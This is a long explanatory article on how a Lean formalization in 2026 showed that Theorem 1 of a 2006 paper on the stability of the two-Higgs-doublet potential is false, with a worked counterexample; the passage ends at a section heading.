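# The physics theorem that failed a computer proof check: the 2006 two-Higgs-doublet paper and its 2026 formalization in Lean

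## The finding, and the physics and software behind it

In March 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith, a researcher in the University of Bath's computer science department, reported that the main theorem of a widely cited particle-physics paper is false. The physicists Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel wrote the paper, *Stability and symmetry breaking in the general two-Higgs-doublet model* (2006), while at Heidelberg. It concerns an extension of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known elementary particles and of every force except gravity. The four physicists presented its Theorem 1 as a complete test of whether the energy of the Higgs fields in any given version of the extended model has a lower limit. Other physicists used the paper as a standard reference on that question for almost twenty years, and Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had doubted the theorem.

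He found the error while rewriting the argument in Lean, a proof assistant in which definitions, theorems and proofs are written as code and the computer checks every logical step. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026), he recalls expecting "a tick-box exercise". He wanted to add the standard results on the model to Physlib, a community library of physics in Lean, and he started with this paper because its mathematical style suggested it would be easy to translate and unlikely to contain mistakes. The error is that the 2006 test accepts certain borderline cases in which the energy has no lower limit.

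Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues have accepted this and revised their text, with a footnote thanking Tooby-Smith for drawing attention to "a missing condition". The *European Physical Journal C*, which printed the original, published a *Correction* online on 6 July 2026, twenty years to the day after it received the first manuscript.

The paper is among its first author's most cited works, according to *Publication data of Maniatis, Markos*, a set of charts on the website of IPMU, a Japanese physics institute. But citations are only a rough measure of how much later work relied on Theorem 1, because physicists may well have cited the paper without using the theorem. The paper also covers symmetry breaking and the masses of the Higgs particles, and Tooby-Smith does not believe the error affects those parts in any major way.

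*New Scientist* covered the story, and a personal blog post that links to its article, *The Audit Era of Science Begins*, took the case as the start of a general move towards machine-checked science. Accounts differ on how much checking had come before, which bears on such conclusions. Machine Herald's *Lean Theorem Prover Catches First Non-Trivial Error in a Physics Paper* (2026), a news item written by an AI model, describes the work as Tooby-Smith's "initial foray" into checking published physics, which suggests that he tried one paper and found it wrong. Tooby-Smith himself says it was "one of the first" research-level papers on which anyone had attempted formalization, which means rewriting a result and its proof in a proof assistant. His description covers the whole field, so other papers may have passed. He also qualifies the claim to a first more carefully than the headline does,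 saying that to the best of his knowledge this is the first non-trivial error that formalization has exposed in a physics paper, and that earlier projects had already found minor imprecisions.

### What a proof assistant checks

Proofs in journals are written in prose and leave out steps that a competent reader can supply, but a proof assistant allows no such gaps. The author writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and previously accepted results. Lean is one such program, as are Rocq, Agda and Isabelle. Kernel's *Fixing Mathematics, one Theorem at a Time*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, explains how this differs from ordinary programming. An ordinary compiler mostly checks that the code is a valid set of instructions, not that it does what the programmer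 wanted. A Lean program contains both the theorem and its proof, so the compiler can check that the proof establishes the theorem.

Two lines are enough to show this. They concern the claim that the function x⁴ − x² never falls below −1/4.

```lean
def V (x : ℝ) : ℝ := x^4 - x^2
lemma V_bounded (x : ℝ) : -1/4 ≤ V x := by unfold V; nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x^2 - 1/2)]
```

The first line defines V as the function that takes x to x⁴ − x², where `x : ℝ` means that x is a real number. The second line is a lemma, which in Lean is the same as a theorem. Its statement comes before `:=` and its proof comes after.

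The proof has two steps. `unfold V` replaces V by its definition. Then `sq_nonneg` supplies the fact that the square of a real number is never negative, applied here to x² − 1/2. Multiplying out gives

(x² − 1/2)² = x⁴ − x² + 1/4,

so the right-hand side is at least zero, and moving the 1/4 across gives the lemma. The command `nlinarith` does this last piece of algebra. It is a search routine that looks for a way to combine known inequalities into the one the author wants.

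Lean accepts these lines. If the author changes −1/4 to −1/5, Lean rejects the proof, and no other proof would work, because the function equals −1/4 at x² = 1/2. But a rejected proof doesn't show that a statement is false. The search may have missed a proof that exists, or the author may have skipped a step. Showing that a statement is false requires a proof of its opposite, which Lean can also check. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that the test behind the 2006 theorem fails, so the evidence against the theorem is more than a rejected proof.

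Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type, roughly the set it belongs to. The number 3, for instance, can have the type "natural number". Tooby-Smith explains in an appendix for readers new to Lean that a proposition is itself a type, and a proof of it is an element of that type. To check a proof, a computer therefore only has to check that an expression has the type its author gave it, which it can do mechanically however long the expression is.

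Lean cannot check whether the definition is the one the author intended. If someone typed x³ instead of x² in the first line, the lemma would still be true, because x⁴ − x³ never falls below −27/256. Lean would accept a suitable proof of it, even though the function was wrong.

The real numbers, the fact about squares and the search routine in the example come not from Lean itself but from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that Lean's users have built together. Tooby-Smith calls it a "standard library" in his slides *Physlib* (2026), meaning a high-quality collection of results that later work can build on. One Mathlib maintainer, in a passage reposted on the link blog skybrian-links, says it has 2.3 million lines of code, written over nine years. Without it, an author would have to construct the real numbers before even stating that V has a lower bound. The physics in the 2006 paper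 also needs complex vectors, their lengths and inner products, and matrices. Mathlib has these too, so Tooby-Smith could define in a single line the space in which a Higgs field takes its values. He says Mathlib and Physlib have made it easier to formalize such a paper.

### Higgs fields, and why some models have two doublets

In physics, a field has a value at every point in space and time, just as a weather map has a temperature for every place. Most fields in particle physics average to zero in empty space, but the Higgs field has a constant non-zero value there. This value gives mass to the particles that interact with the field, including the W and Z bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, and matter particles such as electrons and quarks.

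In the Standard Model, the value of the Higgs field at a point is a pair of complex numbers, called a doublet. Two complex numbers amount to four real ones, so the field can vary in four independent ways. Three of these become part of the W⁺, W⁻ and Z bosons, giving each an extra way to oscillate when it gains mass. The fourth appears as a separate particle, the Higgs boson, which experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found in 2012.

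A two-Higgs-doublet model, or 2HDM, has two such fields, Φ1 and Φ2. In its simplest form, its other particles are the same as the Standard Model's. The two doublets have eight real components in total. The W and Z bosons again absorb three, which leaves five Higgs particles: three neutral ones and a pair with opposite electric charges. The boson discovered in 2012 behaves very much like the single Higgs boson of the Standard Model, but a second doublet is still possible because, for suitable parameter values, one of the Higgs particles in a 2HDM closely resembles the Standard Model's.

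When Maniatis and colleagues wrote their paper, no experiment had found even one Higgs boson, but they spent a section on reasons to consider more than one. Their first reason is supersymmetry, a conjectured symmetry between the particles of matter and those that carry forces. In the Standard Model, any heavy particles that exist add large quantum corrections to the mass of the Higgs boson, and only a very fine cancellation would keep that mass as small as it has to be. Supersymmetry makes the corrections cancel systematically, and the simplest supersymmetric version of the Standard Model requires two Higgs doublets. Maniatis and colleagues also ask, more casually, why there should be only one Higgs boson when matter particles come in three generations, which is at most a hint that there are more.

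Cosmology gives another reason. The universe contains far more matter than antimatter, and the Standard Model cannot produce a large enough imbalance. The review *Theory and phenomenology* (2011) explains that models with two doublets can, because the masses of their Higgs particles are more adjustable and they contain additional sources of CP violation, a difference in behaviour between matter and antimatter. The same review describes a puzzle about the strong nuclear force, whose theory permits a CP-violating term that experiments show is extremely small. Peccei and Quinn noticed that an additional symmetry would remove the term, and that imposing it requires two Higgs doublets. Experiments have ruled out the simplest models of this kind, but more elaborate ones survive and also have two doublets at low energies.

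Adding a doublet rather than a more exotic Higgs field also makes it easier to match the measured ρ parameter, a combination of the W mass, the Z mass and the angle that relates the two forces behind them. Experiments find that ρ is very close to one, and the Standard Model gives exactly one before quantum corrections. Additional doublets preserve that value automatically, whereas many other kinds of Higgs field would change it unless someone tuned the parameters by hand.

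### Potentials and lower bounds

The potential V assigns an energy per unit volume to each possible value of the Higgs fields. The vacuum, the physicist's name for empty space, is the state of lowest energy, so the fields there take values that minimize V.

The function in the Lean example, x⁴ − x², is a simplified potential in which a single number x replaces the field. Its value is 0 at x = 0. As x moves away from zero in either direction, the value falls to a minimum of −1/4 at x = ±1/√2, or about ±0.71, and then rises without limit. A field with this potential does not stay at zero, because it can lower its energy by moving to one of the two minima. The Higgs field has a non-zero value in empty space for the same reason.

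Reversing the signs gives x² − x⁴, which is also 0 at x = 0. This function rises to 1/4 on either side of zero, then falls without limit. It equals −12 at x = 2 and −9,900 at x = 10. No number c is a lower bound, because the function is below c when x² = |c| + 2. A field with this potential could always release more energy by growing larger. It would not stay in the dip at zero permanently, because quantum mechanics allows a field to tunnel through a barrier of finite height. There is therefore no state of lowest energy, and hence no vacuum. Particles in this kind of theory are small disturbances of the vacuum, so the model does not describe a world with particles either.

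Physicists call a potential stable if it is bounded from below, meaning that some number lies below every value it takes. Theorem 1 is about this kind of stability. Some physicists also use "stability of the vacuum" for a different question, which is whether the universe sits at the deepest point of the potential or only in a local dip.

The theorem treats V as a classical function and leaves out quantum corrections. Maniatis and colleagues mention that the physicist Kurt Symanzik long ago questioned whether a lower bound on the classical function matters if the real world is quantum. They cite later work which concluded that a consistent quantum theory does need the classical potential to be stable, but grant that a more detailed study should include the corrections.

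Stability is easy to test for a single doublet. The symmetries of the theory allow V to depend only on the squared length of the doublet, s, and V has the form a·s + b·s², with two parameters a and b. Since s cannot be negative, V is bounded from below exactly when b is positive, or when b is zero and a is not negative. With two doublets, V can also depend on their relative size and the angle between them. It then has fourteen real parameters, four in the part that is quadratic in the fields and ten in the quartic part. The coefficients corresponding to a and b now vary with the direction in which the fields grow, so a test of stability has to cover every direction.

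## How the 2006 paper tested whether a potential is stable

Maniatis and colleagues rewrote the two-doublet potential so that the overall size of the fields and the direction in which they grow appear separately. This let them apply the simple test for a single doublet in each direction. They then found a short calculation that covers all directions at once. The error is in the step from single directions to the whole potential, and the rest of the method is sound.

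### The general potential

The starting point is the most general potential that the symmetries of the theory allow, with no power of the fields above the fourth. In the notation that Tooby-Smith and many other physicists use, its quadratic part is

V2 = m11²|Φ1|² + m22²|Φ2|² − (m12² Φ1†Φ2 + c.c.)

and its quartic part is

V4 = ½λ1|Φ1|⁴ + ½λ2|Φ2|⁴ + λ3|Φ1|²|Φ2|² + λ4|Φ1†Φ2|² + (½λ5(Φ1†Φ2)² + λ6|Φ1|²Φ1†Φ2 + λ7|Φ2|²Φ1†Φ2 + c.c.).

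Here |Φ1|² is the squared length of the first doublet, and Φ1†Φ2 is the inner product of the two doublets, a complex number that measures how much they overlap. "c.c." stands for the complex conjugate of the other terms in the bracket, which makes the total real. The six parameters m11², m22² and λ1 to λ4 are real, and m11² and m22² can be negative despite the square in their names. The other four, m12², λ5, λ6 and λ7, are complex and count as two real parameters each, which makes fourteen in total.

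A direct approach would be to look for the lowest value of this expression over all eight field components. But Ivanov, in *Minkowski space structure of the Higgs potential in 2HDM* (2006), called even the equations for the stationary points too cumbersome to solve explicitly.

### From eight components to four numbers

Most of the information in the eight components makes no difference to the energy. The theory has a gauge symmetry, which means that certain changes to the fields alter their description but not the physics. For the Higgs doublets, such a change multiplies both of them by the same 2 × 2 unitary matrix, which preserves lengths and inner products. These matrices have four real parameters, so only four of the eight variables should matter. Maniatis and colleagues chose these four:

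- K0 = |Φ1|² + |Φ2|²
- K1 = 2 Re(Φ1†Φ2)
- K2 = 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2)
- K3 = |Φ1|² − |Φ2|²

For example, if Φ1 = (1, 0) and Φ2 = (1, 1), the squared lengths are 1 and 2 and the inner product is 1, so (K0, K1, K2, K3) = (3, 2, 0, −1). The pair Φ1 = (0, i) and Φ2 = (1, i) gives the same four numbers, and a gauge transformation turns one pair into the other.

Not every set of four numbers can occur. K0 is a sum of squared lengths, so it cannot be negative. The definitions also give

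K0² − K1² − K2² − K3² = 4(|Φ1|²|Φ2|² − |Φ1†Φ2|²),

and the right-hand side cannot be negative either, because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The four numbers therefore satisfy K0 ≥ 0 and K1² + K2² + K3² ≤ K0².

In an appendix, Maniatis and colleagues proved the converse, that every set of values satisfying these inequalities comes from some pair of doublets. If this were false, a test that covered all such values might reject a potential because of fields that cannot exist. They also proved that two pairs with the same values differ only by a gauge transformation. Tooby-Smith has since proved both results in Lean.

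The inequalities describe a four-dimensional cone with its tip at zero field. It has the same shape as the future light cone in relativity, which is the region of space and time that a signal from a given event can reach. Ivanov built his whole analysis on this similarity, which Maniatis and colleagues mention as a curiosity.

In terms of the new variables, the potential becomes

V2 = ξ0K0 + ξ1K1 + ξ2K2 + ξ3K3

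V4 = η00K0² + 2K0(η·K) + K·EK,

where K is the vector (K1, K2, K3). The fourteen parameters are still there under new names. The four ξ's replace the masses; ξ0, for instance, is (m11² + m22²)/2. The ten quartic parameters are now the number η00, the three components of the vector η and the six independent entries of the symmetric 3 × 3 matrix E. What has changed is the degree. V4 was quartic in the fields, but it is only quadratic in the K's.

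### Separating size from direction

For any non-zero field, K0 is positive, and dividing the other three numbers by it gives the vector k = (K1, K2, K3)/K0. The inequality above then becomes |k| ≤ 1, so k lies in a solid ball of radius 1. K0 measures the overall size of the fields, and k describes their relative sizes and how they overlap. At k = (0, 0, 1) only the first doublet is non-zero, and at k = (0, 0, −1) only the second. On the surface of the ball the two doublets are proportional, and at its centre they are orthogonal and have equal lengths. In the numerical example, k = (2/3, 0, −1/3), which is inside the ball.

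Replacing K by K0·k in the potential brings out one factor of K0 in the quadratic part and two in the quartic part:

V = K0·J2(k) + K0²·J4(k)

with

J2(k) = ξ0 + ξ·k and J4(k) = η00 + 2η·k + k·Ek.

If k stays fixed while K0 grows, the fields grow in a fixed direction, and J2 and J4 are constants. The potential along that direction has the same form as the one-doublet potential a·s + b·s², with K0 as s, J2 as a and J4 as b.

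### Condition C and the grades of stability

The one-doublet test therefore applies in each direction separately. Maniatis and colleagues required every direction to pass it:

for every k with |k| ≤ 1, either J4(k) > 0, or J4(k) = 0 and J2(k) ≥ 0.

This is what Tooby-Smith calls condition C. The 2006 paper describes it as necessary and sufficient for the potential to be "at least marginally stable". It justifies this in half a sentence, on the grounds that the condition is equivalent to V ≥ 0 for K0 → ∞ "in all possible directions".

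Condition C is necessary because, if it fails at some k, V falls without limit as the fields grow in that direction. The argument for sufficiency is that V must have a lower bound overall if it ends up non-negative in every direction. But where J4 is positive and J2 is negative, V becomes non-negative only once K0 reaches −J2/J4. This threshold depends on k, and Tooby-Smith's counterexample relies on that dependence.

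Maniatis and colleagues distinguished three grades of stability:

- **Strong:** J4 is positive for every k, so the quartic part alone makes V rise to infinity in every direction.
- **Weak:** J4 is zero for some k, but J2 is positive at each of them. V still rises to infinity in every direction, though in some of them only because of the quadratic part.
- **Marginal:** condition C holds, but J4 and J2 are both zero at some k. In that direction V is zero however large the fields become.

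The strong and weak conditions guarantee a lower bound. Suppose J2 is positive wherever J4 is zero. Because J2 is continuous, it is also positive at all k close enough to those points, and V is not negative there. In the rest of the ball, J4 is above some positive constant ε and J2 is above some constant −B, so V is at least −B·K0 + ε·K0², which is never below −B²/(4ε). This argument fails in the marginal case because J2 can be negative arbitrarily close to a point where both functions are zero.

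In their first version, from May 2006, Maniatis and colleagues required J2 > 0 wherever J4 is zero, which is the weak condition. They justified it in almost the same words, except that V had to tend to infinity in all directions. That argument also treated each direction separately, but the stricter inequality made it safe to conclude that the potential has a lower bound. A revision introduced the marginal grade, the faulty condition, by replacing J2 > 0 with J2 ≥ 0, and added Theorem 1.

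### How Theorem 1 makes the test finite

The ball contains infinitely many points k, so nobody can check condition C at each one. Theorem 1 replaces them with a short list of numbers to check.

A continuous function on a closed ball reaches its minimum somewhere in the ball. The minimum of J4 must be at a stationary point, either inside the ball, where the slope is zero in every direction, or on the surface, where the slope is zero in every direction along the surface. So if J4 is positive at all its stationary points, it is positive everywhere in the ball.

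Inside the ball, the stationary points satisfy Ek = −η. On the surface, k has to keep length 1, and the standard way to impose this is to introduce an extra unknown u, called a Lagrange multiplier. The equation becomes (E − u)k = −η, where u multiplies the identity matrix. Setting u to zero gives back the equation for the interior, so a single formula covers both cases:

k(u) = −(E − u)⁻¹η.

Maniatis and colleagues inserted this into J4(k) + u(1 − |k|²), the function whose stationary points the multiplier method finds. The result depends on u alone:

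f(u) = u + η00 − η·(E − u)⁻¹η.

Its derivative is

f′(u) = 1 − η·(E − u)⁻²η = 1 − |k(u)|².

The point k(u) is therefore on the surface of the ball if f′(u) = 0, and k(0) is inside it if f′(0) > 0. In both cases the added term u(1 − |k|²) is zero, so f(u) equals J4 at the stationary point. This reduces the search through a three-dimensional ball to finding the zeros of a function of one variable.

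The theorem collects the relevant values of u in a set I:

- every u at which f′(u) = 0;
- u = 0, if f′(0) > 0;
- every eigenvalue of E at which f is finite and f′ is not negative.

When u is an eigenvalue of E, the matrix E − u has no inverse, so the formula for k(u) cannot be used and these values need separate treatment. J4 can still have stationary points for such a u, sometimes a whole circle of them, provided η has no component along the corresponding eigenvectors.

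Maniatis and colleagues state that I has at most ten members: up to six zeros of f′, the value u = 0 and three eigenvalues. The true maximum is seven, because an eigenvalue can belong to I only if its term drops out of f′, which removes two possible zeros. Their example, which they call purely didactic, reaches this maximum with η00 = 0.05, eigenvalues 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and all three components of η equal to 0.002. In this case f′ has six zeros, and f′(0) is about 0.95, so u = 0 also belongs to I. The smallest of the seven values of f is f(0), about 0.049. This is positive, so the potential is stable in the strong sense.

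If the smallest value of f on I is zero, the quartic part does not settle the matter, and J2 comes in. At an ordinary stationary point its value is

g(u) = ξ0 − ξ·(E − u)⁻¹η.

At an eigenvalue, several k can belong to the same u, and the test needs the lowest J2 among them. This is g(u) − |ξ⊥|√f′(u), where ξ⊥ is the part of ξ that lies along the eigenvectors for that eigenvalue. The 2006 theorem then reads the result from the signs:

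| Values of f on the set I | Lowest J2 where f = 0 | Result in the 2006 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | Not needed | Stable, strong sense |
| At least one negative | Not needed | Unstable |
| None negative, at least one zero | Always positive | Stable, weak sense |
| None negative, at least one zero | Never negative, at least once zero | Marginally stable |
| None negative, at least one zero | At least once negative | Unstable |

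If a potential has no quartic part, its stability depends on the lowest value of J2 in the ball, which is ξ0 − |ξ|. The potential is stable if ξ0 is greater than |ξ|, marginally stable if they are equal, and unstable if ξ0 is smaller.

Only the row for marginal stability is unreliable. Tooby-Smith describes the theorem as a reworking of condition C, and the algebra with f and g reproduces that condition, including its mistake.

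The simplest supersymmetric model shows why the paper needed the rows with f = 0. There η is zero, and

J4(k) = p(1 − k1² − k2²) + q·k3²,

with positive constants p and q that depend on the strengths of the electroweak forces. The formulas reduce to f(u) = u + p and f′(u) = 1, and the set I consists of 0, −p and q. At these three values f equals p, 0 and p + q. The zero comes from a circle of directions, k1² + k2² = 1 with k3 = 0, in which the quartic part vanishes whatever the masses are. A test of the quartic part alone can therefore never establish that this model is stable. The theorem requires ξ0 > √(ξ1² + ξ2²) for stability in the weak sense, and Maniatis and colleagues could confirm that this is the condition physicists already knew.

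### Why a finite test was useful

No experiment has measured the fourteen parameters, so physicists who study the model often use a computer to choose many sets of values and discard those that make no physical sense. *Bounds on scalar masses in two Higgs doublet models* (2009) says that any tool that helps to limit "this vast parameter space" is welcome, and begins with the requirement that the potential have a lower bound. These scans can involve many sets of values. For each setting in one plot in *New tools for dissecting the general 2HDM* (2022), Bahl, Carena and colleagues drew 20,000 random sets of quartic parameters, although they were studying a constraint other than the lower bound.

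Many scans can use a simpler test, because they assume an additional symmetry that removes λ6 and λ7. The quartic part is then positive in every direction exactly when

λ1 > 0, λ2 > 0, λ3 > −√(λ1λ2) and λ3 + λ4 − |λ5| > −√(λ1λ2).

The review *Theory and phenomenology of two-Higgs-doublet models* notes that when λ6 and λ7 are present, necessary and sufficient conditions exist but have no simple analytical expression. Ivanov's alternative treats the quartic parameters as a 4 × 4 matrix on the light cone and requires the eigenvalue in the time direction to be positive and larger than the other three. This tests only for strong stability, and writing the eigenvalues in terms of the λ's requires solving a fourth-order equation.

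With Theorem 1, a program can test every direction k for a given set of parameters. It finds the eigenvalues of a 3 × 3 matrix and the zeros of f′, which are the roots of a polynomial of degree six at most, and then checks a few signs. The roots usually have to be found numerically, but the test still covers every direction. A program that instead sampled many directions and looked for a negative J4 might miss a narrow range in which the potential falls, and a finer search would take longer. The theorem also covers the quadratic part of the potential, which the four inequalities and Ivanov's eigenvalue test leave out. Maniatis and colleagues could therefore present it as "a complete characterisation of the stability properties" of the general model.

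## Why the test fails: a potential that passes it but has no lower bound

If a potential meets condition C, it has a lower bound in each direction k, but stability requires a single lower bound that holds for all directions. If there were finitely many directions, the lowest of the separate bounds would hold for all of them. But the ball contains infinitely many directions, so there may be no lowest bound, as in the sequence −1, −2, −3 and so on.

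The mistake is in the order of "for every" and "there is". For every whole number there is a larger one, but it doesn't follow that one whole number is larger than all the others. Similarly, for every direction there is a lower bound, and Maniatis and colleagues wrongly concluded from this that a single bound holds for all directions.

The definition of stability, written in terms of K0 and k, begins with "there is a number c" and continues with "for all" four times, once each for K0, k1, k2 and k3. Condition C, the 2006 condition, contains neither c nor K0, so it needs only three uses of "for all". Tooby-Smith, who makes this comparison, writes that the simplification would have been "hugely beneficial" if it were correct, because a condition without "there is" is much easier to analyse.

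In 1899 Giuseppe Peano used the function (2x² − y)(y − x²) to refute a proposed test for the maxima of functions of two variables. On every straight line through the origin, this function has a local maximum of 0 at the origin. But on the parabola y = 3x²/2 it equals x⁴/4, which is positive away from the origin, so the origin is not a local maximum. The function is positive only between the parabolas y = x² and y = 2x², and each straight line through the origin stays outside that region when close enough to the origin. The two-doublet potential has a similar problem, but at very large fields instead of near a point.

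### How far V dips in a single direction

Take a direction k in which J4 is positive and J2 is negative. As K0 grows from zero, V = K0·J2 + K0²·J4 first falls, because the term with K0 is larger than the term with K0² when K0 is small. Then it turns and rises without limit. Completing the square gives

V = J4·(K0 + J2/(2·J4))² − J2²/(4·J4).

The square is zero at K0 = −J2/(2·J4), so the lowest value of V in this direction is −J2²/(4·J4). V returns to zero at twice that K0 and is positive beyond that.

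The 2006 argument covered only the last stage, where V is no longer negative, and left out the depth of the dip. That omission is harmless for a single direction but not for all of them together. The depth depends on the ratio J2²/J4, which condition C does not limit, because it restricts J2 only at points where J4 is exactly zero. If J2 is negative near such a point and its square shrinks more slowly than J4, the dip deepens without limit as k approaches the point.

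Potentials that are stable in the strong or weak sense avoid this because J4 stays above some positive number wherever J2 is negative, which limits the depth of the dips. This positive bound requires the ball to include its surface. The function 1 − |k|, for example, is positive everywhere inside the ball but gets arbitrarily close to zero near the surface.

In their revised text, Maniatis and colleagues write out the proof for each of these two grades and add a result about paths. In the original, they considered what happens as K0 grows while k stays fixed. They now also let k change, and prove that V rises to infinity on every path with K0 → ∞ if and only if the potential is stable in the strong or weak sense.

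In the marginal case, J2² and J4 are both small near a common zero of J2 and J4, so whether the ratio J2²/J4 stays bounded depends on how fast each shrinks.

### The counterexample

Tooby-Smith found a potential in which J4 shrinks much faster than J2². Its parameters are

m11² = m22² = 0, m12² = i,

λ1 = λ2 = λ3 = λ4 = λ5 = 2, λ6 = λ7 = −2.

The quadratic part is −(i·Φ1†Φ2 + c.c.), which equals 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2), or K2. In the quartic part, the terms with λ1, λ2 and λ3 add up to K0². Those with λ4 and λ5 add up to K1², and those with λ6 and λ7 to −2K0K1. The total is (K0 − K1)². Since K0 − K1 is the squared length of Φ1 − Φ2, the potential is

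V = 2 Im(Φ1†Φ2) + |Φ1 − Φ2|⁴.

Dividing K2 by K0, and (K0 − K1)² by K0², gives the two functions that condition C uses:

J2(k) = k2 and J4(k) = (1 − k1)².

J4 is a square, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if k1 = 1. Because k has length at most 1, the only such point is k = (1, 0, 0). At that point, J2 = k2 = 0, which is not negative. Condition C therefore holds, and this is a marginal case. In terms of the fields, the quartic part is zero only when the two doublets are equal, and the quadratic part is then zero as well. Tooby-Smith expects that many readers "would naively think" such a potential stable.

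A simple choice of fields shows that it is not. Let Φ1 = (t, 0) and Φ2 = (t − i, 0), where t is a real number. Then Φ1†Φ2 = t² − it, whose imaginary part is −t, and Φ1 − Φ2 = (i, 0), which has length 1 whatever t is. So

V = 1 − 2t.

This is −199 at t = 100 and −1,999,999 at t = 1,000,000, and it has no lower bound. The difference between the doublets stays the same as they grow, so the quartic part stays at 1 while the quadratic part keeps falling. (Tooby-Smith's Lean proof of the instability uses a different family of fields.)

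### Why no single direction reveals the problem

The fields in this calculation lie on a straight line that does not pass through zero field. Along this line, the ratio of the two doublets changes and k approaches (1, 0, 0) without reaching it. Condition C applies only to rays, the straight lines that start at zero field and keep k fixed.

To see what happens on the rays themselves, take two doublets of equal length r that differ by a phase θ: Φ1 = (r, 0) and Φ2 = (r·e^(−iθ), 0). Their direction is

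k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0),

a point on the surface of the ball that moves towards (1, 0, 0) as θ shrinks to zero. Each value of θ gives one ray, and K0 = 2r² measures the distance along it. On that ray

V = −K0·sin θ + K0²·(1 − cos θ)².

The formula for the dip gives a lowest value of −sin²θ/(4(1 − cos θ)²). Since sin θ/(1 − cos θ) = cot(θ/2), this is

lowest V = −¼·cot²(θ/2), reached at K0 = sin θ/(2(1 − cos θ)²).

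| θ | J2 | J4 | Lowest V on the ray | K0 at the lowest V | K0 where V is zero again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 | 0.21 | −0.84 | about 2 | about 4 |
| 0.1 | −0.0998 | 0.000025 | −99.8 | about 2,000 | about 4,000 |
| 0.01 | −0.0100 | 0.0000000025 | −9,999.8 | about 2,000,000 | about 4,000,000 |

For small θ, the lowest value is about −1/θ² and occurs at a K0 of about 2/θ³. Dividing θ by ten makes this minimum about a hundred times deeper and moves it to a K0 about a thousand times larger.

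On the ray with θ = 0.1, for example, the quadratic part contributes about −199.7 at K0 = 2,000 and the quartic part about +99.8. The two cancel at K0 = 4,000. Beyond that the quartic part is larger, and V rises to infinity. V also rises to infinity along every other ray except the one at (1, 0, 0), where it is zero however large the fields become.

So V ends at zero or rises to infinity on every ray. But V decreases without limit along the curve through the lowest point of each ray, where θ shrinks as K0 grows. For any proposed bound c, the ray with cot(θ/2) = 2√(|c| + 1) contains a field value where V = −(|c| + 1), which is below c.

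J4 shrinks much faster than J2 because k must stay inside the ball. A straight step from (1, 0, 0) in the k2 direction leads out of the ball. If that step were allowed, J4 would stay at zero, because it depends only on k1, while J2 would be negative on one side, and condition C would fail. To stay inside, k has to follow the curve of the surface, which lowers k1 from 1 by about θ²/2. J4 is the square of that drop, about θ⁴/4. It is positive, so condition C is met, but J2 is about −θ, so J2² is far larger than J4.

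The same thing cannot happen at a point inside the ball. Suppose that J2 and J4 are both zero at such a point and that condition C holds. J4 is a quadratic function with its minimum there, so in any direction from the point it either stays at zero or grows as the square of the distance. Where J4 stays at zero, J2 must also stay at zero, because it changes at a constant rate and would otherwise be negative on one side of the point. Both functions then depend only on the remaining directions. In those directions J4 grows as the square of the distance and J2² grows no faster, so the ratio J2²/J4 stays bounded and the potential is stable. An unstable potential can therefore pass the 2006 test only if the points where J2 and J4 are both zero all lie on the surface of the ball, where the two doublets are proportional to each other.

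### Theorem 1 applied to the counterexample

Theorem 1 contains the same mistake in a form that is harder to see, because it replaces the directions k with values of u. For this potential, its inputs are

- η00 = 1 and η = (−1, 0, 0);
- E = diag(1, 0, 0), the matrix whose only non-zero entry is a 1 in the top left corner;
- ξ0 = 0 and ξ = (0, 1, 0).

The functions f and f′ become

f(u) = u + 1 − 1/(1 − u) and f′(u) = 1 − 1/(1 − u)².

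The first rule for the set I includes every zero of f′. The zeros are u = 0 and u = 2, where (1 − u)² = 1. The second rule includes u = 0 if f′(0) is positive, but u = 0 is already in the set. The third rule concerns the eigenvalues of E, which are 1 and 0 (twice). The eigenvalue 1 is excluded because f is infinite at u = 1, and 0 is already in the set. So I = {0, 2}.

At k = (−1, 0, 0), where the two doublets are exactly opposite, J4 = f(2) = 4, and at k = (1, 0, 0), J4 = f(0) = 0. Neither value is negative, but the second is zero, so the theorem requires a test of J2 at u = 0.

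Because u = 0 is an eigenvalue of E, the relevant quantity is g(0) − |ξ⊥|√f′(0). The first term, g(0), is zero, since ξ0 is zero and ξ is perpendicular to η, which lies along an axis of E. The vector ξ⊥ is the part of ξ along the eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. Here that is the whole of ξ, with length 1. But f′(0) = 0, so the result is

0 − 1 × 0 = 0.

The lowest J2 is exactly zero, and by the theorem's rules the potential has "marginal stability". That is false, because V falls without limit.

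The mistake is in the product 1 × 0. The first factor, |ξ⊥| = 1, is the rate at which J2 changes in the k2 direction, which makes V fall without limit. The second factor, √f′(0), is the distance k can move in such directions while J4 stays at zero. That distance is zero here, so the product is zero whatever the rate of change. The theorem therefore checks J2 only at (1, 0, 0), not at nearby points.

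A small change to the masses gives potentials that the theorem classifies correctly. Setting m11² and m22² to the same number δ adds δ·K0 to V and changes J2 to k2 + δ, so the theorem's test gives δ instead of zero. If δ is negative, J2 is negative where J4 is zero, and the potential is unstable. If δ is positive, the potential is stable in the weak sense. Its lowest value is then about −1/(16δ²) for small δ, which is roughly −6 for δ = 0.1 and −625 for δ = 0.01. This value falls without limit as δ approaches zero, and at δ = 0 the potential has no lower bound.

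The 2006 theorem gave every potential on such a borderline the result "marginally stable", which is sometimes true. Replace the quartic part of the counterexample by

(|Φ1|² + |Φ2|²)·|Φ1 − Φ2|²,

which corresponds to λ1 = λ2 = λ3 = 2, λ4 = λ5 = 0 and λ6 = λ7 = −1, and keep the masses of the original. J2 is still k2, but J4 is now 1 − k1 instead of (1 − k1)². In the directions k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0), the lowest value of V becomes

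−sin²θ/(4(1 − cos θ)) = −(1 + cos θ)/4,

which is never below −½. For any given k1, these directions include the one with the most negative J2, so no other direction has a deeper dip. This potential is stable.

The two potentials have the same J2, and J4 is positive everywhere except at (1, 0, 0) in both. Theorem 1 therefore gives the same result for both, as would any test that uses only the signs of J2 and J4 in each direction. A correct test has to compare the sizes of J2 and J4, so the corrected theorem adds a limit on J2²/J4.

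## How the error was found and proved in Lean

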